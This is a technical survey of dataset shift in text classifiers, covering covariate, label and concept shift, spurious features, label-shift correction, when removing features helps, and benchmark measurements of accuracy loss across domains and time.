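# Dataset shift in deployed text classifiers and repair by human edits to internal features

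## Dataset shift and the parts of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, detectors of abusive comments, and tools that separate favourable from unfavourable product reviews. Developers build a classifier by collecting texts, labelling each with its correct class, and running a learning procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They then use it on unlabelled texts, usually assuming that these come from the same source as the training texts. Often they do not, and accuracy falls. This mismatch between the training texts and the new texts is called dataset shift. One proposed remedy is for people to inspect the trained classifier, find the parts that respond to the wrong things, and switch them off.

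### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a text and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each pair of text and label. Dataset shift means that P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. The joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the kinds of shift by which of these four pieces change and which stay fixed.

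In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the text, stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on reviews of clothes and then runs it on reviews of music. The reviews now mention albums and tracks instead of fabric and sleeves, but a sentence that was favourable before is still favourable. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) reports this test for a small neural network, whose macro F1, a score on which 1 is perfect, was 0.862 on clothes and 0.695 on music. The score was lower on music, even though the correct rule is the same, because a classifier learns the rule only for the kinds of text it was trained on, and covariate shift gives it more texts of kinds that were rare in training.

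Label shift is a change in the shares of the classes, P(y), while the texts within each class look the same as before. A spam filter faces label shift during a wave of spam. If a certain phrase occurs in 30% of spam and 3% of ordinary mail, and spam makes up 20% of all mail, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.71. When spam grows to 60% of all mail, that probability rises to 0.94, even though neither spam nor ordinary mail has changed in style. González and colleagues point out that label shift also changes P(y | x), so a filter that reports probabilities needs recalibration.

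Concept shift is a change in which label a given text deserves. For example, a harmless word may become an insult, so that comments a moderator would have passed last year now count as abuse. The change can also come from the people who define the classes. González and colleagues describe a review site that changes the star rating above which a review counts as positive. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news classifier, for which "local" and "world" depend on where the newspaper is. Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to handle because the old training data doesn't contain the new rule. Switching off part of a classifier cannot teach it that rule, so someone has to supply new labels.

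Real cases mix the three kinds of shift. In 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet, which changed the texts. Over the same period, opinions about individual politicians drifted, which changed the class shares. Terminology also varies. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and several other names. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) uses "class distribution shift" for a different problem, the arrival of classes that did not exist in training, as when users start asking a chatbot to play music and it was trained only on requests about flights and weather.

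### From text to vector to decision

Most neural text classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor turns a text x into a vector f = (f₁, …, f_d), a list of d numbers. Each number is a hidden feature. The final layer turns the vector into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wf + b)

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, and b holds one baseline number per class. Wf + b gives one score per class. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the final values are positive and add up to one.

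Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used networks with 30 hidden features. Each feature scanned every run of two, three or four words for a pattern and kept the strongest match. With two classes, the pattern-finding layers had 27,030 parameters and the final layer had 62. A person can make sense of the 62 parameters in the final layer if someone can identify what each feature responds to.

A classifier with three features shows how the weights work. The numbers are invented, and b is zero.

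| Feature | Responds to | Weight for "positive" | Weight for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | praise ("love it") | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| f₂ | complaint ("came scratched") | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| f₃ | "my … year old" | 0.8 | −0.8 |

For example, a parent might complain in a music review that the disc was scratched when "my 12 year old" opened the case. If the extractor returns f = (0, 1, 2), the score for "positive" is −1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the score for "negative" is −0.6. Softmax then gives "positive" a probability of 0.77, so the model wrongly classifies the review as positive. Fixing the contribution of f₃ at zero changes the scores to −1 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", which lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.12.

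The differences between the weights in a feature's column determine which class it favours, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax output unchanged. In one network for restaurant reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found a feature with weights of 0.137 for positive and −0.135 for negative, which favours positive. Another feature had weights of 0.209 for positive and 0.385 for negative, so it favours negative even though both weights are above zero. Some of the people who looked at the phrases associated with this second feature read them as positive.

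The simplest way to disable a feature is to zero its column in W, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do by multiplying W by a masking matrix. Larger models are harder to inspect. BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, passes 768 features to its final layer, and a single feature may respond to several unrelated patterns. Some researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret. The term "model component" covers hidden features, neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

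### Spurious features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found the "my … year old" pattern in a network they had trained on clothes reviews, where happy parents often used the phrase. The pattern is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not the reason for it.

Spurious correlation is hard to define formally. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call an attribute a and a label y spuriously correlated when P(y | a) ≠ P(y) in the training data. That condition alone would also include "love it", which is correlated with positive labels because it expresses praise. They exclude such cases by having a language model propose only surface patterns that the task does not logically require. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) includes the restriction in the definition itself, requiring that the correlation come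 from the way the training examples were sampled and be absent from an ideal sample of the true task. Since nobody has that ideal sample, calling a feature spurious is a judgement about the task, and a person can often make it without any data from the new source. For example, someone who has seen no music reviews can still know that a child's age is little evidence of a record's quality.

Data may also contain a spurious correlation that a classifier doesn't rely on. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that the second sentence contradicts the first are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether a classifier relies on a cue such as "never", Ravuru and Srivastava edit the cue out of the text and check whether the prediction changes. Of ten cues they tested this way, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model with the same training examples,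 relied on six.

Developers normally check a classifier on a held-out test set, a random portion of the labelled data that they keep out of training. This check can hardly detect reliance on spurious features, because the random portion has the same joint distribution as the rest of the data. A spurious feature's accidental correlation with the label holds there too, so a classifier that exploits it scores higher. In one widely used corpus of real and fake news, all the real articles come from one news agency. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Even with the name removed, DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles. Its F1 was 0.689 on topics absent from training, with the class shares held equal.

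In the same audit, Verma deleted the thousand most informative single words from the vocabulary of a simpler, word-counting classifier, and its F1 on the held-out test fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. The agency's house style ran through the whole text. When a spurious signal is this widespread, there may be no short list of features whose removal would fix the classifier.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a classifier comes to depend on such signals. Sometimes the best possible score on the held-out test requires the spurious feature, so removing it necessarily lowers accuracy on the original source. In other cases, many classifiers, some sound and some not, score equally well on the held-out test, and an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point of training determines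 which one the developer gets. A sound classifier is then just as accurate on the original source, but the developer cannot use the held-out test to find it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which score the classifier on separate subgroups and on data from a different source, and check whether a small edit to a text changes the answer when it should not.

### Measuring loss and repair

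Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be high even when a classifier fails on a rare class, so many studies report F1. Precision (P) for a class is the share of texts assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of texts belonging to the class that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

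Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and its result is never lower than the first and can be as much as 0.5 higher. The scores in *FIND* appear to follow the second formula, because the network's class F1 scores on music reviews were 0.640 and 0.722, which average to 0.681, while the reported macro F1 was 0.695.

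The other caution is that macro F1 depends on the class shares, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves. Label shift can therefore change the score of a classifier that handles each class exactly as well as before. The F1 of a single class also depends on the shares. When Verma tested a linear classifier on unseen topics, its F1 for fake news fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the share of fake articles had also fallen, from 46% to 12%. With the original share restored, the F1 was 0.943, so the change in shares accounted for about three quarters of the apparent loss.

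Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it performs worst. It is designed to expose spurious features, which cause errors when the cue and the label disagree. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to evaluate a toxic-comment detector. They combine two labels with eight identities mentioned in the comments, such as religions or genders, to form 16 groups, and report the lowest group accuracy. Their best result is 70.1%, so the detector still mislabels about three in ten comments in its worst group.

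For repairs, the most useful number is the share of loss recovered:

(edited score − unedited score) / (reference score − unedited score)

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained a network to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. It scored 0.853 on such posts but 0.731 on web pages about religion. After people disabled some of its features, it scored 0.799 on the web pages, recovering 56% of the drop, but its score on the newsgroup posts fell by 0.025. For the move from clothes to music, editing raised the score from 0.695 to 0.701, a recovery of 4%. That figure would be about 8% with plain averages of the class scores, so such percentages are unreliable when the gains are small.

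The choice of reference matters at least as much, because a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The score on the original source is easy to obtain, but the new texts may be harder, in which case no repair could reach it. A stricter comparison uses an oracle, a classifier trained with the labels that the repair method has to do without.

### What people can correct

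*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies and describes several levels at which people can give feedback on a classifier. The oldest and simplest is feedback on labels, where a person sees a text and its class, and confirms or corrects the class. This repairs mistakes in the data, but it does not help with "my 3 year old son loves this", which is already labeled correctly.

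In feedback on words, a person sees one prediction with the words that contributed most to it and marks those that should not have counted, here "year old". The developer then deletes such words from the training texts or retrains the classifier to ignore them. Most of the surveyed work on text classification used this kind of feedback. Because the person sees one example at a time, covering a large dataset takes many judgements, and corrections that are sensible individually can together make the classifier worse.

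When people give feedback on model components, they look at what a feature responds to across the whole training set and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Each decision then applies to every future text. Only one of the 15 studies, *FIND*, asked people to judge a network's internal features. The approach depends on people being able to tell what a component does, and on the component doing only one thing.

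Someone who runs a classifier on texts it was not trained for needs to know how much accuracy it loses and whether they can detect the loss without labels for the new texts. They also need to know how much of the lost accuracy returns if people inspect the classifier's components and disable the ones that do not belong.

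## What theory says about noticing shift and removing features

A developer who runs a classifier on a new source usually has plenty of texts from it but no labels. The developer can estimate P(x, y) for the old source from the training data, but only P(x) for the new one. The conclusions the developer can draw from the new texts depend on what else is known about the shift.

### What unlabelled texts reveal

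When a harmless word becomes an insult but people use it as often as before, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Word counts, hidden features, predicted classes and confidence scores are all functions of x, so their distributions don't change either. No test on the inputs alone can detect this shift, however many texts the developer collects.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, express the point as a sum. They measure how far two distributions differ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two are identical, and use this identity:

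KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y | x)

The left side is the total dataset shift. Unlabelled texts are enough to estimate KL(x) but not KL(y | x), so Maia Polo and colleagues use labels from the new source to test for a change in P(y | x).

A visible change in P(x) is not enough to determine the classifier's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source is identifiable only if the training data, the new texts and some assumption about the shift together determine a single P(y | x).

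In the earlier example, a phrase occurs in 30% of spam and 3% of ordinary mail, and spam is 20% of all mail. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam exactly when it contains the phrase, and the developer can observe only the phrase. At first 8.4% of messages contain it, and the filter is right 84% of the time. Later 19.2% of messages contain it. If this is label shift, spam has grown to 60% of mail, the filter misses most of it, and accuracy is 57%. If it is covariate shift, messages with the phrase have become more common but are as likely to be spam as before, and accuracy is 82%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. Every method that estimates accuracy without new labels therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, which its users may not have stated.

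*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives conditions under which unlabelled texts identify the new joint distribution for a family of changes broader than pure covariate shift or pure label shift. These include that every class still occurs and that no class's distribution of texts is a weighted combination of the others'.

A developer who cannot defend any such assumption needs some labels from the new source. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out how many are needed for classifiers that return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. A class enters the set when the text's score for it passes a cut-off. They construct two new sources that need different cut-offs even though the training data and unlabelled texts are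 the same for both. Any rule that uses no labels from the new source and is reliable on both must return needlessly large sets on one of them, and more unlabelled texts do not help.

Their alternative is an audit using labelled texts. By their formula, the audit needs at least 42 labelled texts per class to set any useful cut-off if the goal is to include the true label at least 90% of the time in each of two classes, with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error in the cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

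### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, unlabelled texts are enough to recover the new class shares. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) derives the correction from the classifier's confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier predicts each class for texts of each true class.

Write P for probabilities in training, Q for probabilities in use, and ŷ for the predicted class. Since Q(x | y) = P(x | y) and the prediction depends only on the text, the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate as before:

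Q(ŷ | y) = P(ŷ | y)

The developer can measure these rates on held-out training data. Summing over the true classes then gives the share of texts that receive each prediction in use:

Q(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ | y) Q(y)

The developer can observe the left side by running the classifier on the new texts, which leaves Q(y) as the only unknown. With two classes, let TPR be the true-positive rate, FPR the false-positive rate, r the share of new texts predicted positive, and π the true share of positives. Then r = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), and solving for π gives:

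π = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the true-positive rate is 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.1, and the classifier predicts positive for 34% of the new texts. The true share of positive texts is (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.30. Of every 100 texts, the classifier correctly flags 27 of the 30 positive ones and wrongly flags 7 of the 70 negative ones, for a total of 34.

With more classes, Lipton and colleagues solve the same equations by inverting the matrix of joint frequencies P(ŷ, y). This gives each class a weight, Q(y) / P(y), and they retrain the classifier with each training text counted in proportion to its class's weight. A developer can also correct the predicted probabilities directly. If half the training texts were positive, the weights in the example are 0.6 for positives and 1.4 for negatives. Multiplying the predicted odds of the positive class by 0.6 / 1.4 turns a probability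 of 0.50 into 0.30.

The derivation fails if a class occurs in use but not in training, because the matrix has no column for it. It also fails if the matrix has no inverse, which for two classes means the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are equal. Sampling error becomes a problem well before the rates are equal, because the formula divides any error in r by TPR − FPR. With 1,000 new texts and known error rates, the standard error of the estimated share in the example is about 2 percentage points. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, it is about 16 points.

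Inverting the confusion matrix can also fail when some classes are rare, because the classifier may never predict them. The remedy is often to build the matrix from predicted probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls this version the soft confusion matrix. The paper also covers a maximum-likelihood method that estimates the class weights without inverting a matrix.

The most serious failure occurs when the texts within a class have changed. Suppose the new source contains more of some spurious phrase, and the false-positive rate doubles to 0.2 without the developer's knowledge. If the classifier predicts positive for 34% of texts, the true share of positives is now 20%, but the formula returns 30%. An unchanged prediction rate shows that nothing has changed only if label shift is the only possible change. For example, if the classes are equally common and both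 error rates rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the classifier predicts positive for half of the texts before and after, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

Some violations of label shift can still be detected. In the example, label shift can never push the share of positive predictions below 10%. A share of 5% in a large sample would imply a true share of −6%, so it rules out label shift. Lipton and colleagues also propose weighting the training texts by the estimated class weights and comparing them with the new texts. If the two sets differ by more than sampling error, something other than the class shares has changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2021) shows that label shift produces a specific pattern, in which the ratio of a text's new frequency to its old one is a linear function of its original probability of being positive.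 When spam grows from 20% to 60% of mail, for example, the ratio is 0.5 plus 2.5 times the probability of spam. These checks can refute label shift but cannot establish it, because they too use only the inputs.

Lipton and colleagues warn that neither the label shift assumption nor the covariate shift assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both the text and the label. In reviews, product category is plausibly such a variable, since it affects both the vocabulary and the share of satisfied customers.

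### When removing a feature helps

Correcting the class shares leaves a spurious feature in place. Whether removing that feature raises accuracy depends on how well it predicts the label in the new source, as an example with two cues shows.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and each text has two cues, each pointing to one of the classes. The core cue agrees with the true label 80% of the time in every source. The spurious cue agrees with the true label 95% of the time in training and a fraction q of the time in use. The cues are independent given the label.

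A classifier that fits the training data well weights each cue by its log-odds of being right, which is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 for the core cue and ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 for the spurious one. Because the spurious cue has the larger weight, the classifier follows it whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is therefore the same as the spurious cue's, 95% in training and q in deployment. Removing the spurious cue makes accuracy 80% everywhere, which lowers it by 15 points on the original source and raises it by 0.80 − q on the new one.

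| q | Unedited | Spurious cue removed | Change in points | Best possible rule | How often the cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 80% | −15 | 95% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 80% | −10 | 90% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 80% | +30 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 80% | +70 | 90% | 26% |

Removing the spurious cue breaks even at q = 0.80, the accuracy of the core cue. Removal hurts whenever q is above that, even if the spurious cue has become noticeably less reliable than in training. At q = 0.50, removal recovers all of the loss measured against the best possible rule for the new source, but only 67% of the loss measured against the training score.

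If the spurious cue had agreed with the label only 70% of the time in training, the classifier would have followed the core cue whenever the two disagreed, so removing the spurious cue would not have changed any decisions.

An editor must therefore judge both a feature's relevance, which is whether it is a reason for the label, and its stability, which is whether its relationship with the label will be the same in use. A feature can have one without the other. A news agency's name is irrelevant to whether an article is true, but deleting it lowers accuracy if the classifier goes on receiving articles from the same mix of outlets. The word "unpredictable" is relevant to whether a review is favourable, but it is praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a car's steering. People can assess relevance from the feature and the training texts alone, but to assess stability they also need to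 know something about where the classifier will run.

Unlabelled texts can help an editor judge stability, provided that the editor already trusts one of the cues. In the example, the cues agree with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. A developer who sees them agree on 26% of texts can solve for q and get 0.10. This calculation is a version of the label-shift correction that treats the core cue as an imperfect label with known error rates. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a general version for two classes. It requires that the stable cue has the same relationship with the label everywhere, that this cue carries some information about the label, and that the stable and unstable cues are independent given the label.

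When these conditions hold, deletion may not be the best repair. At q = 0.10 the spurious cue is wrong 90% of the time, so a classifier that reverses it is right 90% of the time. In a simulation from the same work, the core cue was 75% accurate, while the spurious cue was 95% and 70% accurate in two training sources and 10% accurate in use. An ordinary network scored 9.9% on the new source. A network trained to rely only on stable cues scored 74.9%, and one that also used unlabelled data to relearn how the spurious cue relates to the label scored 89.2%. In a second simulation, which violated the independence condition, relearning still reached 88.6%. Both of the more accurate networks had training data from two sources in which the spurious cue's accuracy differed, so its instability was visible before deployment, but many developers lack such data.

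With a single training source, someone has to decide which cue to trust, and they cannot do so from unlabelled texts alone. The developer would see the cues agree on 26% of texts if the core cue remained 80% accurate and the spurious cue fell to 10%, but also if the spurious cue remained 95% accurate and the core cue fell to 23%. Removing the spurious cue raises accuracy from 10% to 80% in the first scenario and lowers it from 95% to 23% in the second. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes the same point with a geometric example, in which no amount of labelled training data and unlabelled new data shows which of two features to keep.

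### Removal when features overlap

In the two-cue example, the core cue has its own fixed weight, so removing the spurious cue doesn't change that weight. But real features overlap, and Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a spurious feature can then lower accuracy, even when it adds no information beyond the core features.

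In their simplest example, the number to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it gives no evidence about how z₂ affects y. Of the solutions that fit the data, the learning procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Without the spurious feature s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, so it predicts 2z₁. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each and predicts 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so the model with s is more accurate on new data when α is between 0 and 4, and less accurate when α is outside that range. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on the labels and the spurious feature alone can guarantee that removal helps, so balancing the training data to make the spurious feature uncorrelated with the label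 does not guarantee it either.

This comparison is between two separately trained models. Disabling s in the model trained with it has a different effect, because the spurious feature supplied half of a legitimate signal. Only the weight of 1 on z₁ remains, so the prediction for the training example itself drops from 2 to 1. Refitting the final layer after the edit would restore the weight on z₁, but it can also shift reliance onto spurious features that the editor missed. In an example with two spurious features, Khani and Liang found that removing one and retraining raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

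They also tested removal on Wikipedia comments that mention one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". They trained a word-based classifier on 500 labelled comments to detect toxicity, then trained another after replacing the identity terms with a placeholder. Average accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the changes for particular groups were much larger. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, while accuracy on toxic comments containing the word fell by 40. Among the toxic comments, the gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy narrowed from 70.1 points to 28.4. Whether the edit was an improvement depends on which errors matter more to the people who run the detector.

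### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a condition under which a classifier keeps its accuracy even though most of the input has changed. Their idea is that a rule that depends on few features has few ways to go wrong when the source changes. The basic theorem makes these assumptions:

- The input consists of n features, and the true label is a function f of at most k of them. The same f holds in training and in use.
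- The learned rule h also uses at most k features and makes no errors on m independently drawn training examples.
- The features that f or h uses, at most 2k in all, have the same joint distribution in training and in use. All other features may change in any way.

The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every such rule h has an error of at most ε in use, provided that m is at least a constant times

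((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1 / (δε))

Here d is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. It is a standard measure of how flexible the rules are. The k log n term accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. Going from 768 candidate features to a million only about doubles it.

The proof starts from a classical result, which guarantees that h and f rarely disagree on texts from the training source. Whether they disagree on a given text depends only on the features that h or f uses. Those features have the same joint distribution in deployment as in training, so h and f disagree with the same probability in both.

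The overlap has to cover the features of h as well as those of f. Suppose the true label is x₁, and another feature, x₂, is always 0 in training. The rule "x₁ if x₂ is 0, otherwise the opposite of x₁" fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is always 1 in deployment, the rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁ has not changed. The theorem is relevant to editing mainly because disabling x₂ would remove it from the features that must overlap.

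Aaronson and colleagues relax the assumptions in two ways. Exact overlap can give way to partial overlap, with a number r between 0 and 1. Any event on the relevant features that has a probability of at least ε in use must have had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. For noisy labels, where no rule is perfect, they bound the error in use by

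(opt + λ) / r + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, and λ is the lowest sum of training error and error in use that a single rule achieves.

Noise weakens the guarantee considerably. In the two-cue example with q = 0.10 and rules that use one cue, the lowest training error is 0.05, from the spurious cue, and λ is 0.40, from the core cue. The cues disagree on 23% of texts in training and 74% in use, so r is 0.31. The bound is 0.45 / 0.31 = 1.45, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. After someone removes the spurious cue, r rises to 1 and the bound falls to 0.60, while the true error is 0.20. The bound moves in the right direction but is far too loose to predict the result of an edit.

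Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on US census records. They trained classifiers on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using a penalty to control how many of 711 columns each classifier relied on, and tested them on Texans. With about 100 columns, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas, a drop that testing on Californians alone would not have revealed. Accuracy in Texas also fell, to 81.7%, when the classifier used only eight columns. The experiment shows an association between sparsity and robustness, but it does not check the theorem's condition, because the researchers compared the columns one at a time and do not know which ones determine income.

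The theorem is hard to apply to text classifiers mainly because it takes the list of features as given, whereas a classifier learns its hidden features in training. If the extractor learned them from the same labelled texts, the k log n term does not account for the search over possible extractors. The theorem also requires the true label to be a function of a few hidden features. This condition fails if the extractor has discarded information needed to label texts from the new source. And if one hidden feature mixes a genuine pattern with a spurious one, disabling features cannot separate them.

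Aaronson and colleagues partly address this with a second version of the theorem, in which the rule depends on a few directions in the feature space, each possibly a mixture of many features. The guarantee has the same form, but searching over directions takes more data than searching over a list of features. For five features out of 768, the term k log n is about 33, while the corresponding term for five directions, k × n, is 3,840. They show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable in general. They have no algorithm for finding the relevant directions and list this as an open problem.

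## How much accuracy text classifiers lose over time, across domains and in service

Theory describes when a classifier can fail on a new source, but how much accuracy real classifiers lose has to be measured. The measurements come from benchmark studies and from companies that run classifiers. In benchmark studies, researchers train a classifier on one set of labelled texts and test it on another. They know how the two sets differ, but they chose the difference, often because it was known to cause errors. Companies can report on the texts their users send, but they seldom publish the figures needed to calculate a classifier's error rate.

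### Choosing the comparison

One way to measure a loss is to compare a classifier's score on held-out texts from the old source with its score on texts from the new one, as in the fall from 0.862 to 0.695 between clothes and music reviews. However, the new texts may simply be harder to classify. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends keeping the test texts fixed and changing the training texts instead.

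Write S(a → b) for the score of a classifier trained on a and tested on b. The drop that a developer sees then splits into two parts:

S(old → old) − S(old → new) = [S(new → new) − S(old → new)] + [S(old → old) − S(new → new)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the shift. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources, which can be negative.

Koh and colleagues trained BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews in four product categories, such as books and electronics. Its accuracy was 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, shoes and jewellery, where a classifier trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, but the loss does not show in the first two figures because clothing reviews are easier to classify. In a test on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, a classifier trained on reviews from 2006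 to 2013 was 71.4% accurate on those years and 76.0% on later years. On the later years, it was still up to about 3 points less accurate than a classifier trained on them.

The fixed-test comparison requires a large labelled training set from the new source, which most developers lack. Researchers often lack one too, so they use weaker comparisons.

### Unseen users, identity groups and product categories

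Koh and colleagues selected the ten datasets in *WILDS* because models trained in the standard way do markedly worse on the shifted test data. Two of the datasets are for text classification, and the results for both use DistilBERT.

The first dataset consists of Amazon reviews. The training set covers 5,008 users, and the test set covers others. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the user at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%, a gap of 18.1 points. Only part of such a gap is a loss due to shift, as a parallel test on Yelp shows. There the average was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%. With only 25 reviews per person, some scores are low by chance, and Koh and colleagues calculate that chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1% even if the classifier were equally accurate for everyone. The classifier was less accurate for some reviewers than for others whether or not they were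 new. For reviewers whose other reviews were in the training set, the average was 70.9% and the 10th percentile was again 56.0%.

The second dataset contains 448,000 comments on online articles, labelled as toxic or not. Accuracy was 92.2% overall but 56.0% in the worst group, where each group combines a label with an identity mentioned in the comment. The training data include all of these identities, so the 36-point gap arises without a move to a new source. Overall accuracy would fall by the full 36 points if all incoming comments came from the worst group, and by about 3 points, to 89%, if that group grew from 1% to 10% of comments. Training that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, but it did not help on the Amazon reviews.

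Koh and colleagues also describe shifts that they left out of the benchmark because the losses were small. Among Amazon product categories not seen in training, the largest loss they singled out was on clothing. The loss on pet supplies was 2.0 points, and most other categories showed a smaller gap or none, although some of the reference classifiers were trained on fewer reviews, which may have made the gap look smaller. More varied training data helped even with the number of reviews held constant. A classifier trained only on books scored 75.5% on garden products, while one trained on all four training categories scored 79.7%. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2018, a classifier trained on reviews up to 2013 lost at most 1.1 points in any year. Because the benchmark keeps large losses and drops small ones, its averages are weak evidence of how often a shift does serious harm.

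### Training on one period and testing on another

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) used the fixed-test design to study how accuracy changes over time. They assembled eight tasks, seven of them classification, and divided each dataset into periods. For each period, they trained a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on the same number of examples, then compared the copies on the same test texts.

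The largest loss was in predicting a US politician's party from a tweet. A classifier trained on tweets from 2015 had a macro F1 of 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from that year but 48.4 on tweets from 2020. A classifier trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on that year, so the shift accounts for 29.6 points of the 43-point drop, and the other 13.4 arise because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify. The 2020 classifier also did worse on older tweets, scoring only 45.8 on those from 2015. At the other extreme, predictions of a Yelp review's star rating became only about 1 point worse over five years.

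In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) test separately whether a fixed classifier's score falls as the test texts become more recent, and whether a classifier trained on newer labels would do better on those texts. Earlier studies had often conflated the two questions. They used only tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date, which excludes the plainest cases of concept shift. Two of the tasks involved classifying whole texts: Amazon reviews by sentiment, and *New York Times* articles by section. The results below are those for RoBERTa and two of those for GPT-2.

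| Task | Training period | Late test period | Early test score | Late test score | Late score after retraining | Loss due to shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet (Luu and colleagues) | 2015 | 2020 | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
| Type of a scientific term (Luu and colleagues) | 1980–1999 | 2010–2016 | 67.9 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 15.3 |
| Newspaper section (Agarwal and Nenkova) | 1987–1989 | 2002–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 8.4 |
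| Sentiment of a review (Agarwal and Nenkova) | 2001–2003 | 2016–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |

All scores are F1 out of 100. In the first two rows, the early test comes from the training period, and retraining used labels from the late period. In the last two rows, the early test comes from the three years after the training period, and retraining used labels from the three years before the late period.

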